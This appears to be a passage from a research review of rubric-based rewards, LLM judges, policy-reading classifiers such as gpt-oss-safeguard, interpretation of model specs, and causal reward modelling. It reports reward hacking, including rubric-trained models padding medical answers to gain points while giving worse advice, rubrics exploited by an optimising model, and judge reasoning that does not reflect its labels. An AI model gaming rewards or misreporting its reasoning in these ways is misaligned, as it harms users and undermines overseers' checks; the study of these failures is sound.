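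The content of the rubrics may explain why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It is easy to list what an answer should include, but impossible to list every way it might be misleading or bloated. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also language models, which may have their own biases about length. Even so, the panel applied the rubric competently, and the model favoured under the rubric was worse in the panel's own overall judgment.

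### Whether the weighted sum is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes this to the way any plain weighted sum lets points earned on some criteria offset failures on others, as when the 400-milliequivalent answer made up for its wrong dose. Deciding correctly that a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning, while reminding them to drink fluids takes almost none. If the two carry equal weight, a model can raise its score more easily by adding reminders than by improving its decisions about emergency care.

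The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded its answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, the kind published work usually reports. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

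Counterfactual tests before any training showed that the reward gave the model an incentive to name relevant items without analysing them. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the whole scorer's reward changed. Adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

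The proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, the expected gain from making one of them more likely to hold is

(group's share of the total weight) × (probability that the answer meets all the others in the group).

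Isolated easy points are therefore worth little. Each group also has a failure clause, which voids the group if the answer contains a named mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric is split into a treatment group (the dose, its explanation and the pitfall) and a calculation group (everything else). The answer with the wrong dose now loses all the treatment points, so its score drops from 0.81 to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. The short, correct answer still scores 0.49. Grouping nearly closes the gap, but the answer with the wrong dose still ranks higher because the two groups' scores are added together.

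The experiments also produced a partial recovery:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
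| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only the aggregation raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points, while shortening the answers barely affected it. This is good evidence that the weighted sum causes part of the damage. But even ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the loss. The researchers attribute much of the remaining loss to the addition that still occurs between groups. That can't be the whole explanation, because using a single group, which eliminates this addition, did no better. Missing criteria and grading mistakes, the causes that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, probably account for some of the remaining loss.

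The effect also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum cut appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

One overall rating did about as well as ProRubric and much better than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues also found that implicit aggregation did best. This is awkward for an auditor, because in both studies the most transparent way of combining the grades trained the worse model. ProRubric is a compromise. Its judge returns one verdict for each group of criteria, so an auditor can see which phase of the protocol failed but not which criterion.

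### Rubrics from language models and from experts

Language models wrote the rubrics in nearly all these experiments. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions where the honest answer is that the evidence is inconclusive. One question requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full credit on one criterion, with a note that this was the only defensible answer because no trial existed. Under this rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

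For each of 150 such tasks, the researchers had a language model write a rubric. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. A smaller model graded this answer and an honest one, and a checker compared the high-scoring answer with a prepared statement of what the evidence supports. A rubric failed if an answer that went beyond the evidence scored at least as well as the honest one. The 11 models that wrote rubrics had failure rates of 8% to 26%. On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared statements never failed on these tasks.

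Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rates of three of these models on the hard tasks, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. These rates are uncertain, because replacing only the checker, with the same rubrics, answers and grades, changed one result from 33% to 76%. The study also did not train a model. An attacker that can read the rubric may find a weakness faster than a model in training, which receives only scores, though training allows far more attempts.

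Human-written rubrics work better than machine-written ones in some comparisons. Zhang and colleagues gave judge models 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, and the judges chose correctly about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Extra computation did not close the gap. But Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained on human-written and machine-written rubrics scored about the same on HealthBench, at 34.8% and 35.9%. One likely reason is that the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer to work from. Without it, the score fell to 32.0%.

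Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how experts at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, write criteria for training. They give three reasons why some criteria train badly:

- Criteria that are too small can award partial credit to a confidently wrong answer, so the experts use the smallest unit that still means something.
- Criteria can take a request too literally. If someone fluently summarises a Spanish economics article and asks for help improving their Spanish, a literal rubric rewards lists of beginner vocabulary.
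- Ambiguous wording makes the judge erratic. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed when the judge objected to "his heart". The experts rewrote it to specify repeated initial stressed consonants, and the judge then agreed with them.

Before training, the experts check each criterion by grading an answer by hand and comparing their verdict with the judge's. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. This counterfactual test shows whether the judge responds to the relevant feature, but not whether it ignores irrelevant ones.

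After training on about 900 of these expert-written examples, a 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. Its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. This is the best evidence here that rubric training can work as intended, but it comes from a single training run, and people checked for reward hacking by reading a sample of answers. The tasks, such as scheduling and business writing, also include many explicit instructions, so a rubric can capture more of what the user wants than it can in a medical consultation.

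### How accurately judges grade one criterion

A rubric can only work as written if the judge grades its criteria correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges agreed with the majority of their stronger panel on single criteria. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92% to 93% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the original experiments, agreed 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its mistakes were giving credit that the panel refused. Training rewards answers that get this undeserved credit, so the model learns to produce more of them. If errors were independent, even a judge that is right on 92% of criteria would grade all eight criteria of an eight-item rubric correctly for only about half of answers.

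Agreement between judge models and people varies widely. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked 600 of GPT-4o's grades by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them. Most disputes were over subjective qualities such as clarity. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on nine sets of human-labelled answers. Their main judges matched the human label 70% to 81% of the time on yes-or-no criteria. On criteria with several levels, exact matches ranged from 13% for essays by language learners to about 72% for answers to everyday questions. Human raters matched one another on only 51% to 73% of the multi-level grades, so some of the judges' mismatches reflect criteria on which people also disagree.

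On those everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the human labels. A judge could therefore have come close to the 72% by relying entirely on the author's identity, which is a forbidden reason.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that taking the median of several judges' verdicts was never significantly better than using the best single judge. They also measured how often ordinary judge models shared the errors of two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors on the multi-level criteria, three ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The figures for the other decision model were 86.5% and 48%.

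Many of Jev's confident errors were on items that the human raters had also disagreed on, so the judges may share a reasonable reading of an unclear criterion. Either way, agreement among judges is weak evidence that a grade is right. The studies of long training have the same limitation, because they used stronger language models to detect the mistakes of weaker ones and would have missed any mistakes that both made.

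Developers may also choose judges that give no reasons because they are faster. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to grade each criterion from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, without explaining the grades. Using the probe as the reward produced a higher-scoring model than using an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. Judging took 10.7 times as long with the larger judge.

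### Whether a failed rubric can be corrected

Supporters of rubrics reply that people can at least inspect these failures. Shan and Shao list readability and control among the main reasons for using rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues call theirs a "transparent alternative to opaque reward modeling". If a rubric rewards the wrong thing, someone can read it, find the faulty criterion and rewrite it, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

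Several of these cases support the reply. Anyone who reads the ivermectin rubric can find the bad inference, because its author wrote it in a note. The experts repaired the alliteration criterion by adding a definition. Mahmoud and colleagues needed criteria in words to count how much weight went to including things, and the ProRubric researchers could test a new grouping on existing answers before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) builds on the same advantage with a method for repairing rubrics before training. Developers can correct scalar reward models too, but less precisely, as the overcorrection for length showed.

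But someone has to notice the failure first, and the rubric score does not reveal it. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the training reward averaged 98% over the last 200 steps, while the stronger judge's score was below its peak. In each case the researchers found the problem using something outside the rubric, such as a stronger judge, the physicians' separate criteria or a prepared statement of the evidence. Reading every criterion is also impractical. The medical dataset in *Rubrics as Rewards* alone contains about 155,000 criteria, which would take one person about 1,300 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

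Attempts to correct the rubrics have only partly worked. The model trained with ProRubric still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and many rubrics remained exploitable despite the instruction to reward faithful use of evidence. Rewriting a criterion also can't fix a judge that misreads it.

Missing criteria are the hardest flaws in a rubric to correct. A doctor reviewing the medical rubrics line by line might approve every criterion, since each describes something a good answer could reasonably contain. The model trained on them met more criteria of this kind but gave worse advice, partly because no criterion penalised burying an urgent referral under thousands of characters of other material.

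## gpt-oss-safeguard and the interpretation of written rules

A rubric in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards* covers the answers to one prompt, while a written policy has to cover every case of its kind, including cases its writers didn't foresee. On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released two judge models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which read a policy and a text and decide whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI meant them for content moderation, but a developer who wants to reward a model for following a written policy needs a judge with the same skill.

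### A policy as an input

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts these models with ordinary safety classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under some policy. It never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the "unsafe" examples have in common, much as a reward model infers labellers' reasons from their choices. gpt-oss-safeguard receives both the policy and the content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then gives a label.

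Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that explain how to cheat, then decides to allow them for single-player games. If the forum uses a classifier, it has to relabel its examples and retrain, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard a moderator adds a sentence to the policy. The models' weights are also public, so if the forum publishes its policy, an outsider can download the model, repeat a decision, and rerun it with one sentence of the policy changed. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with the company's own Rule-Based Rewards grader.

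OpenAI also uses written policies to train the models that talk to users. In deliberative alignment, on which safe-completion training builds, a model learns the policies themselves. OpenAI says this improves considerably on its earlier safety training. Changing a policy learned this way takes more training because the policy is in the model's parameters, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy as input each time it runs.

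### What the training rewarded

gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, and rewarded it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. According to the company, this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgment.

That is plausible, but the reward checked only the label. A model received the same reward whether it reached the expert's label by reading the policy carefully or by relying on a general sense of what is harmful. The two methods would produce different labels only where a policy departs from common opinion, for instance by allowing something that most policies forbid. The training therefore encourages careful reading only to the extent that its tasks include such cases, and OpenAI has not described the mix of tasks.

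OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company wants to understand how the models reason about policies, and cites a joint position paper on keeping chains of thought useful for monitoring. A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning might learn to write what graders like. The drawback is that nothing in training makes the reasoning follow the policy. The report warns that the chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A moderator who reads a convincing argument from the policy therefore can't assume that the argument produced the label, which the hidden-label experiments examine directly.

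### How accurate the labels are

In OpenAI's main test, the judge received several policies at once and had to label each text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if every label matched the experts'.

| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the policy training) | 32.5% |
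| gpt-oss-20b (before the policy training) | 32.1% |

The policy training affected scores far more than model size did. It added nearly 14 points to the larger model and more than 11 to the smaller one, which then slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, a much more capable general model.

The absolute figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not give the number of policies. If errors are independent, 46.3% corresponds to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, and about 93% with ten. The lead over gpt-5-thinking also depends on the test. On a moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022, the larger safeguard model had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the safeguard model scored 79.3% and gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%.

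OpenAI says, without giving a figure for the difference, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier that is not given the policy can therefore predict how experts will apply it better than a model that is. gpt-oss-safeguard may misinterpret the policy, but the policy may also be incomplete, and the labels may record many decisions about borderline cases that nobody wrote down. In that case, an auditor who reads the policy sees only part of the rule the experts apply.

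Reading a policy is also slow, and OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner will review, so content the classifiers miss is never compared with the written policy.

### Deleting a rule

The counterfactual tests described so far mostly change an answer and hold the judge's instructions fixed. For a judge that reads a policy, changing the policy while holding the text fixed is just as informative. Alloula and colleagues did this by redefining "unsafe", and found that most verdicts did not change.

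In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a cleaner version. They took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rules that each text broke. The remaining policy didn't forbid the text, so a judge that followed it should have changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

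A judge that calls nearly everything safe would do well on this test for a bad reason. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B may have benefited from that, since its F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9%. But the reasoning version and DynaGuard had almost equal F1 scores, 55.1% and 56.6%, so the gap between 82% and 36% probably reflects how much each one's verdicts depended on the rules. Shuffling the rules should change nothing, yet it lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three judges flagged almost nothing. DynaGuard's verdicts evidently depended on having a policy, but much less on which rules were in it.

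Li and colleagues built LPG-4B, a judge designed to be fast and faithful to the policy. It compresses its reasoning into ten internal vectors that nobody can read, then outputs a verdict with the numbers of the rules broken. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Its training data included justifications of the correct verdict, written by a larger model that already had that verdict. The lack of a readable argument may not be much of a loss for auditors, because they can easily test a rule number by deleting that rule and running the judge again.

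Newer work applies the same idea to images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs one image with two policies that call for opposite verdicts, and gives credit only when the judge gets both right. A judge that applies one fixed standard of safety can never earn that credit. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an organisation may have too many policies to supply at once. Its model first finds the applicable policy in a tree that the organisation can edit, then classifies the content under it. In tests on AI agents, a separate component that grants or denies permission averaged 1.33 seconds of review time per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a trained language-model judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either, so the test can't show which one applies policies better.

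### Exceptions and conditions

Rules in a real policy modify one another. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges handle this, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The judge had to list exactly which rules each conversation broke under three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policy contained about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make otherwise acceptable conduct a breach. In a conversation about privacy, for example, asking about location data triggered a requirement to obtain written consent. The hardest policy used the same kinds of rules but in a fictional vocabulary, so that the judge could not rely on familiar ideas of harm.

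| Judge | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The two bottom rows explain much of the collapse in the row above them. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied its relevant exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply an exception placed next to its rule, but it rarely found the right one among 29 rules. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards used narrow questions for much the same reason. This remedy requires people to decide in advance which exceptions belong with which rule.

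The errors were often ones a careless human reader might make. GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and concluded that the chatbot had endorsed a claim it had quoted or denied. When applying exceptions to a rule, judges tended to rely on a phrase that resembled the exception's trigger and ignore context that ruled the exception out.

These percentages probably understate what the judges can do. Language models wrote the policies and decided the correct labels by majority vote. If each label had even a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only about 72% of the 16-rule lists would be entirely correct. The policies were also long. In *SafePyramid*, the conversation and policy together averaged 1,600 tokens at the easiest level and 4,300 at the hardest. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens did best in early testing, though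 longer ones can work, and that adding policies causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy.

### When judges read the same rule differently

*SafePyramid* assumes that each rule has one correct application, and its human reviewers removed the ambiguous cases they found. Real policies still contain such cases, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they matter. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, wrote requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as doing what a user asks and protecting the user's business. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave, and asked each whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with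 it.

Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses, or 72.3% on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Judges that flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

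(0.723 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

This is conventionally considered moderate agreement. If a developer used one of these judges to reward compliance, replacing it with another would change the verdict on 23% to 32% of the responses, even with the same Spec. The rate would surely be lower on ordinary conversations, since the researchers designed the test conversations to be difficult.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the text rather than carelessness. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude judged that the omission itself violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Another user asked the model to rewrite, in slang and emojis, a great-grandmother's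 account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model declined. Gemini and Claude disagreed about the refusal, and both had defensible readings of the Spec. Gemini approved, citing a passage that lets a model push back like a conscientious employee, and Claude objected, citing a passage that lets users transform their own material.

### Measuring ambiguity

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for centuries. Legislatures and agencies rewrite unclear rules, and courts follow accepted principles for interpreting existing ones. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), most of them at Princeton University, tried both methods on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

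They measure ambiguity by assembling a panel of reasonable interpreters and recording how evenly it splits. If a fraction p of the panel says that a response complies with a rule, the disagreement is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. On a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The average over many conversations is the rule's score.

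One panel consisted of five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The panel split most often, on 94% of conversations, over a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection from discrimination. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, a literal judge could fail any answer that doesn't mention equal rights, while another would consider the rule irrelevant.

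The researchers then told all the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, trying 12 strategies adapted from legal practice on 5,000 WildChat conversations that included the first 1,000. Among these strategies, "narrow" reading keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, "broad" reading serves the rule's purpose, and "negative implication" treats whatever a list leaves out as deliberately excluded. The best strategy for each rule reduced its average entropy by between 0.14 and 0.26, but no strategy was best for every rule. Negative implication reduced the entropy of the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55 but barely affected a rule about showing caution. Broad reading reduced the entropy of a rule against making assumptions about the user from 0.59 to 0.40 but did not reduce that of a rule about preferring human control (0.64 to 0.66). A developer would have to test strategies on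 each rule to find the best one, and much of the disagreement would still remain.

### Rewriting a rule

Rewriting worked much better, at least by this measure. Here the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, prompted to apply each of the 12 strategies in turn. The researchers trained a smaller model to revise rules, with the reward

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original wording).

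The revisions were tuned on conversations that had caused sharp disagreement and then tested on the same 5,000 WildChat conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

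The first rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". A pancake recipe given to a user who asked for one violates the literal wording, because it doesn't oppose any of these things, but it satisfies the rule's purpose. If eight of the 12 strategies lead to "complies" and four to "does not comply", the entropy is 0.92. Under the revised rule, a response "must not promote or condone" the same things. A recipe plainly doesn't, so all 12 strategies lead to "complies" and the entropy is 0.

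Suppose a student asks how the Inquisition tortured its prisoners, and the model gives an accurate, neutral account. The original rule arguably requires the model to include some condemnation, while the revised rule doesn't. The revision turns a duty to speak against torture into a ban on supporting it, which may well be a better rule, but is a different one. A majority of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, although He et al. use this rule to illustrate how a revision can shift meaning.

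Without the term for similarity, a revision can badly distort the rule. The researchers also tried simply prompting a model to propose revisions and keeping the one with the lowest entropy. From the rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity, this method produced a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This is reward hacking applied to the rule itself, because judges will rarely disagree about whether a response contains a rhyme.

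Even the more sensible revisions may have succeeded partly because of the choice of panel. He and colleagues measured the benefit of rewriting on a simulated panel, in which Qwen2.5-32B alone applied the 12 strategies, and one model is a poor substitute for several different ones. The equality rule was among the most stable on the simulated panel, yet it divided the five real models more than any other rule. The torture rule was among the most disputed on the simulated panel but divided the real models on only 24% of conversations. It is therefore unclear whether different models would also agree more about the new wording.

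### Agreement and correctness

Low entropy can also mean that every judge has made the same choice on a point the text leaves open. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) document a case in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, using the official grading regulation and a reference answer. The examiners and models gave similar scores on ten of the answers.

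The other five answered a question for which the regulation doesn't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners treated this as good work with a flaw and gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10. The third considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one.

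Three leading models agreed with one another far more than the examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. The regulation doesn't settle the question, so the models' higher agreement reflects a shared preference rather than a better understanding of the text. The sample is very small, but the mechanism is general. Developers often choose a judge because it agrees with most human graders, which screens out any judge whose ratings differ from the majority's, even if those ratings are well founded. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judge models share errors, which is further evidence that models can agree without being right.

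### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle cases in advance ("no posts with more than three links"), from standards, which state an aim and leave its application to judgment ("no spam"). Much of the evidence above favours rules. Judges disagree less about a ban on condoning torture than about a duty to oppose it, and an auditor can test a precise rule by deleting it or editing a text to cross its boundary. OpenAI advises people writing policies for gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule prevails in a conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

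This advice is hard to follow perfectly. The guide's own sample policy on spam puts pyramid schemes, such as an offer to earn money by recruiting members, in its second most serious category. A later line puts anything involving "financial harm or fraud" in the most serious category, which requires escalation. A pyramid scheme fits both descriptions, and the policy has no clear rule for which category applies.

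The case for standards is that nobody can foresee every situation. A precise rule gives a definite answer even where its author would have wanted a different one, as the literal rubric for the fluent Spanish learner did. He et al. add that vague wording helps people who disagree to adopt a common text, and lets the text adapt as circumstances change. But they argue that vague standards work in legal systems because institutions control how people apply them: courts give reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and precedent binds later judges. A judge model that scores answers during training has no such controls, so if it interprets "harm" oddly, the model being trained learns that interpretation.

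OpenAI has nevertheless moved some way towards standards. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and "care". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision retires much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps firm safety boundaries, so the result is a mixture of rules and standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

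OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a framework for how models should behave. The Spec is not a set of instructions for a reward model, but it could affect scores if a developer used it to write grading criteria or gave it to a judge, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did with an earlier version. The judge would then have to decide what "care" requires of a particular answer. Worked examples can narrow that choice, somewhat as legal precedents do, if they deal with difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers.

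## Crome: training a reward model to disregard forbidden attributes

Crome, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind, puts its rules into training examples instead of a written policy. It trains an ordinary reward model on extra pairs of answers, in which either one answer is better because of a permitted attribute or the two answers tie. The finished model receives no policy or rubric, so there is none to misapply, but outsiders also have no text to check its scores against.

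In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues assume that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and on a few "causal attributes", such as accuracy and relevance. Its other features, the "spurious attributes", may accompany quality in the training data but don't contribute to it. In symbols,

R* ⊥ S | Q, C,

which means that for anyone who knows the question Q and the causal attributes C, the spurious attributes S carry no further information about the true reward R*. Training tries to give the learned score the same property. The causal attributes are the permitted reasons and everything else is forbidden, so developers don't have to list the forbidden reasons, a list they could never finish.

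### Building the pairs

The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 comparisons. For each comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question and both answers and listed five attributes that should matter. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.

In causal augmentation, the same language model rewrites answers one attribute at a time, improving the rejected answer or worsening the chosen one while aiming to change nothing else. To make the global-warming answer less accurate, it wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". Pairing each rewrite with its original gives ten new pairs per comparison, each with a known winner.

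For neutral augmentation, the researchers took two answers to one question, paired them with an unrelated question, and labelled them a tie. In one published example, two summaries of a John Fletcher comedy became answers to a question about the RS232 and RS485 serial communication standards. Neither summary answers that question, so the reward model shouldn't score one higher for being longer or better organised.

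A reward model trained on the original comparisons then scored the new pairs. The researchers kept pairs where the model gave the correct winner a probability below 80%, and ties where it gave either answer a probability above 70%. This cut the data from 21 times the size of the original dataset to about 3.5 times.

For a pair with a winner, training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie in which the two scores differ by d, it uses

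−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

### Accuracy and bullet points

Suppose the question is why Earth has seasons. The right explanation is the tilt of Earth's axis, and a common wrong one is that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Accuracy is a permitted reason and bullet points are a forbidden one, but a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons has learned

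r = 1.0 × accurate + 1.2 × bullets.

It gives a wrong answer in bullet points 1.2 and a correct answer in prose 1.0.

A causal augmentation pairs the correct bulleted answer with a bulleted copy that blames distance from the Sun. Both have bullets, so the 1.2 cancels and the gap in score is the coefficient on accuracy. Training raises that coefficient. If it reaches 2.5, the correct prose answer beats the wrong bulleted one by 1.3. But when a prose answer and a bulleted answer are both correct, the model still prefers the bulleted one 77% of the time, because training on this pair doesn't change the coefficient on bullets.

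Neutral augmentation can take two correct answers about the seasons, one bulleted and one in prose, and attach them to a question about removing wine stains. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward gap of 1.2 comes entirely from the bullets, and the tie loss pushes it towards zero. If the reward formula used the same bullet coefficient for every question, this would remove the preference for bullets on all of them.

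A neural network is more flexible and could learn to give bullet points no credit in irrelevant answers but full credit in relevant ones. It has to make this distinction for accuracy, since a correct and an incorrect account of the seasons tie as answers about wine stains, but the correct one must win when the question is about the seasons. The network can't learn from the ties alone to treat bullet points differently from accuracy. In the final version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) say such ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the answer is relevant, which is weaker than never rewarding them. Whether the model also ignores bullet points in relevant answers has to be tested, and the experiments give a partial answer.

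### What the training changed

The researchers built reward models from three small open-weight models released in 2024. They made a scalar version of each, which scores every answer separately, and a pairwise version, which reads two answers and selects the better one. The table shows how often they picked the better answer on RewardBench, a test of chat, safety and reasoning. RRM is an earlier method that also uses answers from other questions but doesn't identify attributes.

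| Base model | Form | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
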